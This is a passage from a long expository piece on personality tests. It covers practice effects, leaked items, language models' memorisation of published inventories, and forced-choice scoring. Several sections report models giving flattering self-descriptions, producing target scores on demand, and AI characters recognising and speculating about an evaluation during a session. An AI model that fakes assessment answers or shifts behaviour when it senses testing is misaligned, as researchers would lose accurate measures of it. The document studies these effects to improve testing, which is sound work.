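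A practice effect is a change in the average score caused by having taken the test before. Scores also vary between runs, but in no consistent direction. Suppose a model scores 4.0, 4.4, 4.1, 4.3 and 4.2 on conscientiousness in five fresh sessions. A researcher who stopped after two would see a gain of 0.4 points, even though the first session could not have influenced the second. Researchers therefore need several fresh sessions to measure how much scores vary without practice.

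The amount of variation depends on the model. *PTCBENCH* (2026) measured it with an intraclass correlation, which is 1 when repeated assessments agree perfectly. For a single assessment, the correlation was 0.67 for GPT-4o mini, 0.87 for a Claude model and 0.96 for a Gemini model. Averaging several assessments brought it above 0.91 for every model. Agreement fell somewhat when the prompt described a situation, for example to 0.79 for the Claude model.

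More recent models can be very consistent when given a detailed role. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs*, asked six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to play patients from published case descriptions. Each model answered an eating disorder questionnaire in up to 50 independent runs per patient. For five of the six, the standard deviation of the total score was about 2 to 4% of the average, and for 30% of the combinations of item and condition the answer was the same in every run.

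However, with the full case descriptions, the models consistently overstated the severity of the patients' symptoms, by an average of 0.7 to 1.8 points on a scale from 0 to 6. A model can thus repeat a score almost perfectly without describing its assigned character accurately. It can also repeat a flattering self-description that is inaccurate.

### Earlier answers in the same conversation

If a researcher repeats a test within one conversation, the model can use its first set of answers, so a practice effect is possible. Earlier items and answers can also influence later ones within a single test, and most of the evidence concerns this case. For example, Salecha and colleagues found that models gave more flattering answers when a prompt contained more items.

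Sandhan and colleagues compared presenting items in isolation with presenting them in a conversation that kept all the earlier questions and answers. When they reworded the response options between runs, GPT-3.5 Turbo received the same score three times on only 12% of isolated items, but on 70% when it could see the conversation. The earlier answers seem to set a pattern that the model continues. People who want to be consistent can produce a similar result, but the model could produce it without wanting to be consistent.

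Asking the items in one conversation also shifted the trait scores from those obtained when each item was asked separately, most of all in GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. In Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B, the scores depended noticeably on the order of the questions. Developers have since replaced all these models, but the finding shows why high consistency within a conversation is weak evidence of a stable trait, since the model may only be matching its first few answers.

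Haase and colleagues came closer to a real retest by giving five models the questionnaire three times during a conversation of nine exchanges. Between the first and third tests, scores rose significantly in four models, by 0.08 to 0.22 points on the six-point scale, and fell slightly but not significantly in the fifth. The models were portraying patients, so a higher score meant more severe symptoms, not a better impression. They also talked about eating between the tests, so the rise could come from settling further into the role rather than from having answered before.

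A questionnaire can also change what a model does next. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) measured how often models abandoned an answer when a user disagreed. Several models almost never did so if they had just described themselves as independent in the same session, but they gave way 75 to 100% of the time in a separate session. The reversal was almost complete for Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1. The models' behaviour on other tasks was stable across sessions, so the effect isn't general. Where it does occur, giving the questionnaire first can make a model's self-description look more accurate than it is.

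A long test may also give a model more clues that someone is testing it. Brennan and Cheong (2026), in *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents*, reported on 17 AI characters that ran on the same model. Each character answered 15 standard prompts, on topics such as ethical judgment and emotional support, in one continuous conversation. The characters often recognised that they were being evaluated, and this awareness grew over the session. A character written to be sceptical called the prompts a "lightning round" and later speculated that the evaluator was checking whether its advice changed between scenarios.

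Brennan and Cheong call these observations illustrative, because each character received each prompt only once. They didn't measure whether growing awareness changed a personality score, and they have since moved to fresh sessions with repeated runs. The observations still suggest how a second test in the same conversation could differ from the first even if the model didn't use its earlier answers.

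Researchers could separate these influences with a design like that of Anvari and colleagues. In some conversations, a model would take an inventory twice. In others, it would do an unrelated task of the same length in place of the first test. If the final scores differed between the two groups, the first test would be the cause, not just the length of the conversation.

### Products with memory and later versions

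Some chatbots carry information from one session to the next. In *Tailored to you* (2026), researchers summarised a user's previous sessions at the end of each day and added the summary to the next day's prompt. If one of those sessions had included a personality test, the summary could have mentioned the test, the model's answers or the user's reaction to them. A practice effect is therefore possible in chatbots with this kind of memory. The study was about personalised conversations and didn't retest the model, so it doesn't show whether scores would change. Researchers can avoid the problem by turning memory off.

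A new version of a model doesn't remember the old version's session, but its training data may include published transcripts or discussions of earlier tests. That would be item exposure rather than practice, more like the retailer's rumour than a manager's second attempt. New training can also change the model's general behaviour, so a different score might reflect a different character.

Scores don't necessarily change between versions. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) cites research in which GPT-3.5 Turbo's Big Five scores stayed stable across two versions and about four months of regular testing. It also reports that stability varies considerably with the model, the test and the trait. Researchers therefore have to check reliability again for each new version.

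### No news of failure

Job applicants' scores rose most after they had failed, especially when they learned what had gone wrong or could get advice. A language model normally gets no feedback on whether its answers were good enough, because the researcher calculates the score after the session has ended. Even if the model had access to its earlier answers, it would have no particular reason to change them, and the human evidence suggests that it might repeat them, as the passing candidates did.

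The developer, however, may see the result. If it dislikes the score and changes the model's training, the next version may score better, as an applicant might after reading feedback. That is a real improvement only if the model's behaviour has changed along with its answers.

A researcher could also show the model its earlier answers and tell it that they had led to rejection. Holladay and colleagues varied feedback among applicants in a similar way. The model should be compared with one that sees the same answers but isn't told of a rejection, since any difference between the two would then come from being told of the rejection and not from having taken the test before.

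## Leaked and published test items

A language model may have read a test in training, although in an empty chat it can't remember an earlier attempt at it. Job applicants sometimes see items in advance too, because earlier applicants pass them on, websites post them and researchers print them in journals. How much seeing them beforehand helps depends on how much the test taker could have worked out from the items alone.

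### What a leak gives away

On an ability test, a leak gives away the answers. In a typical numerical reasoning item, applicants see the series 5, 7, 14, 16, 32, 34, 68 and have to give the next number. To solve it, they have to notice the pattern of alternately adding 2 and doubling. An applicant who has heard that the answer is 70 earns the point without working out the pattern.

The flattering answer to "Am always prepared" is obvious from the item, so a leaked personality test is useful mainly for information that isn't in the items. The scoring key shows which trait each item counts toward and in which direction, which helps with less obvious items such as "Don't like to draw attention to myself". The employer's ideal profile shows which trait scores are worth raising. At the hotel and casino company that Hausknecht studied, an applicant who knew the weights could have ignored sociability,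 which didn't count. If the test contains hidden checks for faking, a leak may also reveal which items belong to them.

### Students who shared test questions

Hiring tests are easy to leak. Do (2010) explains in *Test Coaching on Assessments of Cognitive Constructs* that applicants don't pay to take them, so employers have less money for new items than academic testing companies do. Many employers keep using just one or a few forms of a test, so items can spread quickly. Most of an item bank was available after about eight months on websites that collect questions from computing certification exams.

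To measure how much casual sharing helps test takers, Do recruited 400 psychology students at the University of Illinois. They took one form of a test with 15 numerical and 15 verbal reasoning items, then a parallel form with different items of similar difficulty. Between the two forms, 247 students spent five minutes in small groups discussing anything that might help. About half of each group had taken form A and the rest form B, so students could hear about the items they would see next. The other 153 took both forms without a discussion.

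On the second form, the students who had shared information scored 0.27 standard deviations higher in numerical reasoning and 0.51 higher in verbal reasoning. But they had also scored slightly higher on the first form, so it is fairer to compare how much each group improved. The difference in improvement was 0.13 in numerical reasoning, which was not statistically significant, and 0.32 in verbal reasoning. Do had expected the larger effect in numerical reasoning, because the rule behind a number series is easy to pass on. The students may have had too little room to improve there, since they already averaged almost 14 out of 15.

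Even the smaller figures may overstate the value of the leaked items. The sharers gained only about half a point across the 30 items, while the other group lost between 0.7 and 1.0 points, perhaps from fatigue. The discussion also gave the sharers a break, and they could exchange general strategies as well as questions.

More complete leaks have larger effects. In a 2006 experiment described by Do, participants received a cheat sheet with either correct or incorrect answers. Their scores differed from a control group's by a moderate to large amount. They relied on the sheet for both easy and hard items instead of working out the answers.

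### Reading about the inkblots

In the Rorschach test, people say what they see in ten inkblots, and a psychologist scores their responses for signs of mental disorder. It is much harder to guess which responses look healthy than on a questionnaire, so we might expect a leak to help a lot. Nicholson's *Answers to the Rorschach Test Revealed* reported that a Canadian physician posted all ten inkblots on Wikipedia in 2009. Psychologists later classified the top 88 results of two Google searches for Rorschach information and judged that 19% posed a direct threat to test security. Some psychologists' own websites revealed sensitive details.

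Psychologists then tested whether such reading helps by giving 50 volunteers either the Wikipedia article on the Rorschach or an irrelevant article, and offering money to encourage them to fake good. Those who read about the test gave fewer responses, but more of the common ones that psychologists call populars. They also scored higher on several measures of how well their responses fitted the blots, but these differences disappeared once the researchers controlled for populars, so the article had mostly taught people to give common answers.

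*How dangerous is Wikipedia?* describes an experiment in which 86 people took the Rorschach normally and then again while faking good. Before the second test, 44 of them studied the Wikipedia material. It helped them avoid responses that fit the blots badly, but made no significant difference to most other scores. The group that read the material and the group that didn't both improved their scores for coping, control of emotions and dealing with other people.

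Another experiment compared psychiatric outpatients who tried to look healthy on the Rorschach with and without advice from the internet. Neither group succeeded. Patients who had the advice gave unusually guarded responses, 57% of which relied on the shape of the blot alone.

The same patients took the MMPI-2, a long self-report inventory for diagnosing mental disorders. Both groups of fakers scored in the normal range on its clinical scales, so they didn't need the advice to choose healthy answers. But the advice changed which of the test's validity scales, the built-in checks on honest answering, detected them. One scale detected both groups, a second detected only the group without advice, and a third detected only the group with it.

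Researchers have since repeated this experiment with 63 violent offenders. According to their report, *Incarcerated Violent Offenders' Ability to Avoid Revealing Their Potential for Violence*, the outpatients in the original experiment failed to imitate healthy performance on either test. For the MMPI-2, this is true only if the validity scales count as part of the performance.

This is close to the best evidence available on self-report inventories, but the patients received general advice, not a leaked scoring key. The Illinois students also took a Big Five inventory, but only before their discussion, so the experiment can't show whether sharing would have changed their personality scores. König and Jansen found that explaining the scoring rule helps people fake, but they didn't give out the items either. A simple experiment could test the effect of a leak directly by giving some volunteers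 the actual items and key a week before they apply, and giving others equally long advice without them. Until someone runs it, we can mostly only infer how a leaked personality test would affect people's scores.

### How test owners protect their items

The International Test Commission and Association of Test Publishers' *Guidelines for Technology-Based Assessment* (2022) is the main international source of advice on protecting items. It lists prior knowledge of the test first among the ways to cheat. It defines risk as the likelihood of an event multiplied by the damage it would do, and advises test owners to spend their money on the threats with the highest risk. According to the Association of Test Publishers' *Welcome to the ITC/ATP Technology Based Assessment Guidelines (TBA) Committee*, a July 2025 update added guidance on generative AI and its implications for fairness, security and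 validity.

The oldest protection is to keep tests away from the public, such as by selling them only to qualified users. The American Board of Professional Psychology's *Protecting Test Secure Information* quotes neuropsychologists who say professionals must protect test contents from inappropriate disclosure to non-psychologists. The Buros Center for Testing removes test items from the reviews it publishes, under its *Test Security Policies*. This approach relies on everyone with legitimate access to keep the items private, and it can't stop test takers from remembering them.

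Supervised testing makes it harder to photograph the questions, copy from a neighbour or get help from a friend. But, as Do points out, a supervisor can't tell whether a test taker already knew the questions.

Test owners can also make each item less likely to come up again by writing parallel forms, drawing on a large pool of items, or using an adaptive test, which chooses each item based on the test taker's earlier answers. The US Army's Tailored Adaptive Personality Assessment System (TAPAS) chooses pairs of statements this way, and the paired format is designed to resist faking even when applicants know the items.

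Drawing test items from a large pool makes leaked items less useful. Suppose an applicant remembers ten items and tells a friend, who then takes a 50-item test. If the employer has only one form, the friend will recognise ten items. If the employer draws 50 items at random from a pool of 500, the friend will recognise only one on average. This protection weakens as more of the pool leaks.

When items leak, the owner can search the web for them and ask sites to take them down, but this assumes the owner finds them before many applicants do. A sudden rise in pass rates can reveal a leak the search missed. The guidelines also suggest a verification test, in which people who first took the test unsupervised take another under secure conditions. If the second test uses the same leaked items, though, it will confirm who the test taker is but not that the score is honest.

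### The case for publishing items

Lewis Goldberg, the psychologist who started the International Personality Item Pool (IPIP), thought secrecy and copyright were holding back personality research. If a publisher owns an inventory, researchers may have to pay for it and ask permission to shorten, reword or translate it. They may also be unable to examine the scoring or compare the inventory freely with its competitors. Public-domain items have none of these restrictions, and many experiments on language models depend on them. Salecha's and Meyer's teams both used IPIP inventories, so other researchers can repeat their work with exactly the same items.

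Neither approach is right for every test. The International Test Commission's *Directrices sobre la seguridad de los tests, exámenes y otras evaluaciones* (2014), the Spanish edition of its security guidelines, advises balancing the risk of cheating and theft against the cost of prevention, and exempts self-assessments and practice tests. A research volunteer who has read the IPIP website has little reason to use what they learned, but a job applicant has an obvious one. Publishing personality items that make it obvious what they measure also gives away less than publishing ability test questions.

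Goldberg's solution has an unintended drawback for research on language models, because the public IPIP website may end up in their training data.

### What language models know about inventories

Han and colleagues measured data contamination from four inventories in 21 language models. The BFI-44 measures the Big Five, the PVQ-40 personal values, the MFQ moral concerns and the SD-3 the Dark Triad. The models included versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Qwen, GLM and Llama. The most recent were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which have since had successors. Each model did each of five tasks three times.

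In the first task, the researchers gave the model only an inventory's name and an item's number, and asked it to write out the item. After removing refusals, they used cosine similarity to compare the meaning of each answer with that of the real item. Cosine similarity is 1 for texts that the software treats as identical in meaning and near 0 for unrelated ones. As a baseline, they compared the real items with a short definition of the trait, which someone could write without having seen the inventory.

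In the second task, the researchers removed the most informative word from an item and had the model supply it. The missing word could be almost anything, so random guessing has no clear success rate. The researchers instead used the 10th percentile of the 21 models' scores as a rough comparison. They assumed that low-scoring models had less exposure to the inventories, although even these models might have been exposed to some items.

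The third task was to match each item to the trait it measures. The score, F1, falls when a model assigns the wrong items to a trait or misses the right ones. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing among five traits gives about 0.2.

In the fourth task, the model saw an item, its trait and the possible answers, and had to give the number of points for each answer. Here lower is better, because the measure is the average error in points. Someone who guesses at random on a scale with K points will be wrong by

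(K² − 1) / 3K

on average, which is 1.60 points on a five-point scale.

The last task, target score matching, was the closest to faking. The model received the item, the trait and a target score, and had to choose the answer that would produce that score. The targets were the lowest, middle and highest scores. On a five-point scale, a random answer misses the lowest or highest target by 2 points on average and the middle one by 1.2, so the average error across the three targets is 1.73.

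| Task | Baseline | Average of 21 models | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling an item (similarity) | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Supplying the missing word (share correct) | 0.16 to 0.41, depending on the inventory | 0.39 | 0.79 |
| Matching items to traits (F1) | 0.20 with five traits | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Scoring the answers (error) | 1.60 on five points, 1.94 on six | 0.44 | 0.01 |
| Reaching a target score (error) | 1.73 on five points, 2.17 on six | 0.45 | 0.10 |

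On average, the models' recalled versions of the items were no closer to the originals than a plain description of the trait would have been. The averages for individual inventories are more informative.

| Inventory | Trait description | Average of 21 models | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFI-44 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.67 |
| PVQ-40 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| MFQ | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| SD-3 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.70 |

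Han and colleagues conclude that models know the BFI-44 and PVQ-40 best, and note that the main papers on these inventories are the most cited. The evidence for the PVQ-40 is weaker than it looks. On average, the items that models recalled matched the real items less closely than the trait descriptions did. Models supplied 57% of its missing words on average, and 19 of the 21 models supplied at least 41%, which suggests that many of the words were easy to guess from the rest of the sentence.

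The best evidence of memorisation is GPT-5's performance on the BFI-44. It answered about 86% of the requests for an item, and another model rated the answers' similarity to the originals at 5.74 out of 6. It also supplied 84% of the missing words, compared with an average of 34%. A model probably couldn't do this so well without having read the inventory or something that quoted it.

Some of the other high scores depend on few answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.95 for recalling the MFQ, but it declined 97% of the 96 requests, so the score is based on about three answers. GPT-5's 0.70 on the SD-3 comes from the roughly 30% of requests it answered. These models may have answered only when they were confident. The task can also underestimate memorization, because a model that can reproduce an item but not its number gets little credit.

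### Exposure or transparency

Near-perfect matching of items to traits isn't good evidence that the models had seen the inventories. The trait behind an item such as "Am always prepared" is obvious, and a model that understands English and knows what conscientiousness means should be able to match the two on first sight. Han and colleagues treat the 0.94 as a sign of memorised evaluation procedures, but they didn't test the models on unpublished items, so we can't tell how much of the matching comes from memory.

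The scoring task has the same problem. The prompt named the trait and told the model to reverse the scoring where the item required it, so a person who had never seen the BFI-44 could follow the instructions. Some models still did badly, such as Llama 3.1 405B, whose average error of 2.29 was worse than guessing.

Matching a target score doesn't seem to require memory either. GPT-5-nano had a recall score of 0.28, below the baseline, yet it reached target scores as accurately as GPT-5, with an error of 0.10. Qwen3-14B had a recall score of 0.20 and an error of 0.15. GPT-4o recalled more than either but had an error of 0.77. Models that recalled more did tend to have smaller errors, with a correlation of −0.43 across all 21 models. General ability could explain this, since a more capable model may be better at both remembering text and following instructions.

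Target score matching shows that many models can produce almost any score on request. This matters for the study of faking, however the models learned to do it. But the prompt specified the score, so the result doesn't show that models adjust their answers toward a particular score when they take an inventory without a target.

Researchers could separate the effects of exposure and transparency by writing new items that measure the same traits as the published ones and match them in length, vocabulary and obviousness. They would keep the new items private and test the same models on both sets. In an invented example, a model matches 94% of published items and 93% of new ones to the right trait, but fills in 80% of missing words in the published items and only 40% in the new ones. Exposure would then explain almost none of the model's accuracy in matching items to traits and about half of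 its accuracy in filling in missing words.

The same design could show whether exposure changes a model's personality score. Suppose a large group of people averages 3.6 on both the published and the new conscientiousness items, and a model scores 4.5 on the published items and 4.1 on the new ones. The model's 0.4-point difference would be a sign of exposure. Without the human results, we couldn't rule out that the new items are harder to agree with.

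A developer could run a better experiment by training two copies of a model and adding a new inventory with its scoring key to the training text of only one. The developer could also train a third copy on the inventory with a wrong key, like the false cheat sheets in the 2006 experiment. If the third copy gave answers that scored high under the wrong key, it would be relying on what it had read and not on the wording of the items.

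### Security when the test taker may have read the manual

Most security measures rely on test takers having seen little of the test and on the test's owner being able to limit what they see next. A language model may have been trained on the items, the manual, the scoring key and decades of research on faking before anyone decides to test it.

Restricting sales of a test does little once its items have reached a training set, perhaps through a thesis appendix or a leaked copy. The test's owner usually can't check whether this has happened, because few developers publish everything they train on. Taking down a web page prevents later models from being trained on that page but doesn't change a model that has already learned from it. Monitoring the web and keeping items out of published papers are therefore still worthwhile, because they can limit the exposure of future models.

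Supervision has limited use. A researcher can turn off web search so that the model can't look up the scoring key during the test, but this doesn't remove what the model already knows.

A large item pool protects a test because people remember only a few items and tell only a few friends. A model's training data could include every item in a published pool, whether it contains 50 or 5,000, so parallel forms and adaptive tests made from public items offer no protection against exposure. If the pool is secret, these methods work much as they do with people. Shuffling the items would work against a model that has memorized answers by item number, but not against one that has memorized the statements or can interpret them.

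Rewording published items does not help much either. Salecha and colleagues found that paraphrasing made little difference to models' shift toward flattering answers. A model can use what it has learned about a trait whether the statement is "Am always prepared" or "I get things ready in advance".

Unpublished items are the most promising safeguard against exposure, as long as they don't leak. Researchers could write twice as many items as they need, collect human answers to all of them under a confidentiality agreement, and publish only half. Other researchers could then use the published items freely, as Goldberg wanted. The private half would serve as a verification test. If a new version of a model improved on the public items but not on the private ones, exposure would be a likely reason.

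Testing a model can leak the items. A researcher who sends private items to a commercial chatbot gives them to the developer, who may keep conversations for training unless the terms of service rule it out. A contract that forbids this would serve the same purpose as the confidentiality agreements that the International Test Commission and Association of Test Publishers recommend for item writers and translators. Researchers can also run an open model on their own computers, or mark files with a unique string so that developers who look for it can filter them out of training data.

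A model could still fake its answers if the test items were kept secret. It could recognise what a new statement measures, and it may have learned from the research literature that tests include claims of unlikely virtue. A new item such as "I have never been late for anything" would be easy to recognise as one of these.

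## Forced-choice tests and human fakers

Even when items are kept secret before the test, an applicant can see that "Am always prepared" is a flattering description. The forced-choice format, which dates from the 1940s, is supposed to make that knowledge less useful. Respondents choose which of several statements fits them best, instead of rating each one separately. If all the statements are equally flattering, none is the obvious choice.

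### One block, answered twice

Psychologists call the statements that appear together a block. Suppose raters have judged the three statements in this invented block equally desirable. The respondent is a sociable but disorganised person who wants the wedding consultant's job.

| Statement | Trait | Honest rating | Faked rating | Honest rank | Faked rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Am always prepared | conscientiousness | 2 | 5 | 3rd | 1st |
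| Make people feel at ease | agreeableness | 4 | 5 | 2nd | 3rd |
| Feel comfortable around people | extraversion | 5 | 5 | 1st | 2nd |

The applicant can claim all three virtues in the rating format, but in the forced-choice format, moving "Am always prepared" to the top pushes the other two statements down. An applicant who doesn't know which trait the employer wants has no good reason to change their honest ranking, though they might rank the statements at random.

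A block can also consist of unflattering statements. In *Does multidimensional forced-choice prevent faking?*, Wetzel, Frick and Brown (2020) had people rank "I am a loner", "I dislike myself" and "I am not interested in other people's problems", so respondents had to put one of these faults first. A second version of the test replaced "I am a loner" with "I warm up to others quickly", which made the best answer obvious.

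The format has several variants. In PICK, respondents choose the statement that fits them best, often from a pair. In RANK, they put the whole block in order. In MOLE, short for "most and least", they mark the statement most like them and the one least like them. Candidates at the hotel and casino company that Hausknecht studied did this. In a graded comparison, respondents see a pair and rate how much better one statement fits than the other.

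Researchers can break any of these answers into comparisons between two statements. A full ranking of n statements contains n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, which is one for a pair, three for a block of three and six for a block of four. With three statements, RANK and MOLE give the same information, because the unmarked statement must rank in the middle.

### Two people with the same total

The traditional scoring method gives points for rank. In a block of three statements, the trait behind the first choice gets three points, the next gets two and the last gets one. Suppose a test has ten blocks, each with one statement for each of three traits. Ana and Ben always rank the statements in the order of their true trait levels, measured from 1 to 7.

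| Trait | Ana's true level | Ana's points | Ben's true level | Ben's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 5 | 10 | 4 | 30 |
| Agreeableness | 6 | 20 | 3 | 20 |
| Extraversion | 7 | 30 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 18 | 60 | 9 | 60 |

Ana is more conscientious than Ben, but Ben gets three times as many points for conscientiousness. They get the same number of points for agreeableness, although Ana's true level is twice as high. Scores like these, which add up to the same total for everyone, are called ipsative. They correctly show that conscientiousness is Ben's strongest trait and Ana's weakest, but not which of the two is more conscientious, which an employer choosing between them needs to know.

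The fixed total also distorts the correlations between traits. One score can rise only if another falls, so if the scores on k traits have equal variance, their average correlation must be −1/(k − 1), whatever the respondents are like. This is −0.5 for three traits, −0.25 for five and −0.03 for 30, so the distortion is much smaller in tests that measure many traits.

Scores that allow comparisons between people are called normative. A forced-choice test can produce them if the statements in each block all measure the same trait. Many other tests are quasi-ipsative, or partly ipsative. Their totals differ somewhat between people, for instance because some statements are reverse-keyed.

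### A model of the choice

Psychologists have tried to get normative scores out of ordinary forced-choice answers with a statistical model, the Thurstonian item response model, which Brown and Maydeu-Olivares introduced in 2011. It builds on Louis Thurstone's work on comparative judgement in the 1920s. Schulte, Holling and Bürkner (2020) explain in *Can High-Dimensional Questionnaires Resolve the Ipsativity Issue of Forced-Choice Response Formats?* that each statement has a utility for each person, meaning its psychological value or appeal to them. For a statement i that measures trait a, the utility is

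t_i = μ_i + λ_i η_a + ε_i

Here μ_i is the statement's average utility across people, and η_a is the person's level on the trait, in standard deviations from the average. The loading λ_i measures how strongly the statement is linked to the trait, and is negative for a reverse-keyed statement. ε_i is random error with variance ψ_i².

The person prefers statement i to statement k, which measures trait b, if t_i is larger than t_k. Because the model assumes normally distributed errors, the probability of this choice is

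P(i over k) = Φ[ (μ_i − μ_k + λ_i η_a − λ_k η_b) / √(ψ_i² + ψ_k²) ]

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Suppose two statements have the same average utility, loadings of 0.8 and error variances of 0.36. Someone who is one standard deviation above average in conscientiousness and average in extraversion will choose the conscientiousness statement with a probability of Φ(0.8 / 0.85), or 83%.

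When the loadings are equal, the choice depends only on the difference between the two traits. But if one statement is reverse-keyed, its loading is negative, and the subtraction in the formula becomes an addition. The choice then depends on the sum of the traits, which indicates how high the person scores overall. If we know two traits differ by 1 and add up to 3, we can work out that they are 2 and 1. Researchers do something similar with less certain information. They estimate the loadings from many people's answers, then look for the trait levels that best explain each person's choices.

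Without reverse-keyed statements, there is very little information about the overall level. Bürkner (2022), in *On the Information Obtainable from Comparative Judgments*, gives formulas for the most that one pair can contribute:

information about the average of the two traits = (λ₁ − λ₂)² / (2 − λ₁² − λ₂²)

information about their difference = (λ₁ + λ₂)² / [4(2 − λ₁² − λ₂²)]

More information means a more precise estimate. A pair of statements with loadings of 0.8 and 0.6 provides 0.04 units of information about the average and 0.49 about the difference. If the second statement is reverse-keyed (loading −0.6), the pair provides 1.96 units about the average, which is 49 times as much, and 0.01 about the difference. If the two loadings are equal and have the same sign, the pair provides no information about the average.

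Schulte and colleagues simulated tests of five to 30 traits to see how much this matters. Earlier simulations had found that tests of five or fewer traits, which include Big Five tests, were never precise enough in realistic conditions when every statement was keyed the same way. Even with 30 traits, 1,000 respondents and realistic loadings, the typical error was 0.46 standard deviations. The margin of error around an average person's score would then include 63% of the population. The scores also remained partly ipsative. The Thurstonian model was usually more reliable than adding up points, but by no more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

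Thurstonian scoring hasn't clearly improved predictions of job performance either. Schulte and colleagues describe a study in which Thurstonian scores had an average validity of zero, while traditional scores from the same questionnaire had a validity of 0.38. Other comparisons found the two methods about equal, or Thurstonian scoring slightly better.

### Why equal exaggeration cancels out

The same formula shows why the format can resist faking. Suppose a faker answers as though every desirable trait were higher by the same amount, f. The part of the formula that depends on the traits becomes

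λ_i(η_a + f) − λ_k(η_b + f) = (λ_i η_a − λ_k η_b) + f(λ_i − λ_k)

If the loadings are equal, the last term is zero and f disappears, but if they are only similar, a small part of f remains. The table shows what happens to the person in the earlier example if they exaggerate both traits by one standard deviation.

| Loadings of the two statements | Chance of choosing the conscientiousness statement, honest | Same chance, with both traits exaggerated |
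|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 83% | 83% |
| 0.8 and 0.6 | 79% | 84% |
| 0.8 and −0.6 | 79% | 99% |

The argument also holds for fakers who react to the wording of a statement without imagining a better version of themselves. They in effect add a bonus to the utility of each flattering statement. If two statements are equally flattering, the bonuses cancel out.

The applicant may still be exaggerating every trait, which would show on a rating scale but doesn't show in choices between matched statements. The employer also can't recognise someone who really is outstanding on every trait, because a high overall level drops out of the formula just as f does. Ipsativity and resistance to uniform exaggeration are therefore largely the same property.

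Data from real tests fit this argument. *It's All Relative* (Chawota, Speer and colleagues, 2026) compared forced-choice tests with matching rating-format tests in 49 samples. Blocks of equally desirable statements were more likely to produce ipsative scores, and Thurstonian and similar scoring didn't fully solve this problem unless some blocks were unbalanced. The more ipsative tests showed less inflation from faking, but they also measured the intended traits less well.

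Exaggerating only some traits can change which statements a person chooses. If the person in the example exaggerates conscientiousness by one standard deviation but not extraversion, their chance of choosing the conscientiousness statement in the equally loaded pair rises from 83% to 97%.

In the wedding consultant's block, the faker gains two points for conscientiousness and loses one each for agreeableness and extraversion. With fully ipsative scoring, the changes always add up to zero, so the average change across all traits would be zero even if every applicant faked. When we read studies of faking, we therefore have to look for inflation in the traits that the job calls for.

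Even at the hotel and casino company, whose test wasn't fully ipsative, the failing candidates gained an average of 0.44 on the scales that counted but only 0.23 across all eight.

### How much inflation remains

*Does Forcing Reduce Faking?* (Cao and Drasgow, 2019) reports the most favourable result for the forced-choice format. In this meta-analysis, scores were only 0.06 standard deviations higher overall in high-stakes situations than in low-stakes ones. The inflation was larger for traits that were highly relevant to the job, reaching 0.23 for conscientiousness. Tests were harder to fake when the statements in a block were equally desirable.

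The overall figure is probably too low for another reason. Much of the data came from one study of more than 120,000 people who took TAPAS, the US Army's adaptive test. The supposedly honest group took TAPAS alongside tests that were part of real selection, and nobody told them that their TAPAS answers were only for research. They may have been trying to impress the Army too, in which case the study compared two groups with much the same motive.

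A 2021 meta-analysis excluded that study and pooled 82 samples totaling 106,266 people. Its results for real applicants, corrected for measurement error, clearly show the trade-off between traits.

| Trait | Applicants' inflation, d |
|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 0.43 |
| Agreeableness | 0.07 |
| Extraversion | −0.07 |
| Emotional stability | −0.12 |
| Openness | −0.24 |
| Average | 0.01 |

The average suggests no faking, but conscientiousness, the trait employers most often want, rose noticeably. Its inflation before the correction was 0.35, not far below the 0.45 that Birkeland and colleagues found, mostly with rating-format tests. A few very large samples probably dominate these figures, so they may not apply to every employer.

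The researchers concluded that people fake more in experiments than in real selection. This is true of emotional stability, where scores rose by 0.42 when the same people answered honestly and then faked. Conscientiousness scores rose almost as much among applicants (0.43) as in those experiments (0.47).

They also concluded that quasi-ipsative tests resist faking better than ipsative ones, but their results for conscientiousness depend on the type of study.

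| Type of study | Ipsative tests, d | Quasi-ipsative tests, d |
|---|---|---|
| Same people, honest and then faking | 1.27 | 0.49 |
| Separate honest and faking groups | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| Real applicants | 0.15 | 0.43 |

Quasi-ipsative tests did better only in experiments that tested the same people twice, and the figure of 1.27 comes from 366 people. In the other two types of study, ipsative tests showed less inflation, as the cancellation argument predicts. This evidence doesn't support a general preference for quasi-ipsative tests.

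Most of these comparisons are indirect, because the forced-choice and rating-format tests differed in content and were taken by different people. *Comparing Forced-Choice and Single-Stimulus Personality Scores on a Level Playing Field* (Speer, Wegmeyer and colleagues, 2023) included only studies that used matched tests in both formats. Faking raised forced-choice scores by an average of 0.41 and ratings by 0.75. For traits desirable in the situation, where inflation matters most, the increases were 0.61 and 0.99. The best estimate is therefore that forced choice removes about 40% of the inflation in those traits.

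### Smaller shifts, but are the answers more honest?

Wetzel and colleagues randomly assigned 1,867 people to one of three versions of a Big Five test. One group ranked statements in 20 blocks of three, with the statements in each block matched for desirability. Another group ranked the same blocks, except that seven contained a statement more desirable than the other two. The third group rated each statement separately. Everyone answered honestly and then again as if applying for a master's programme in psychology, with instructions that described the ideal candidate on all five traits. The researchers also asked experts to fill in the test as the ideal candidate would.

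| Version | Inflation of conscientiousness, participants | Inflation of conscientiousness, experts' ideal answers | Average validity, honest | Average validity, faking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched blocks | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.19 | about 0.10 |
| Some unmatched blocks | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.26 | about 0.10 |
| Ratings | 1.62 | 3.06 | 0.22 | about 0.10 |

Matched blocks reduced the inflation of conscientiousness by about 70% compared with ratings. Even the experts could raise their conscientiousness scores by only 0.74 standard deviations, because they were told to score high on every desirable trait but had to choose between those traits.

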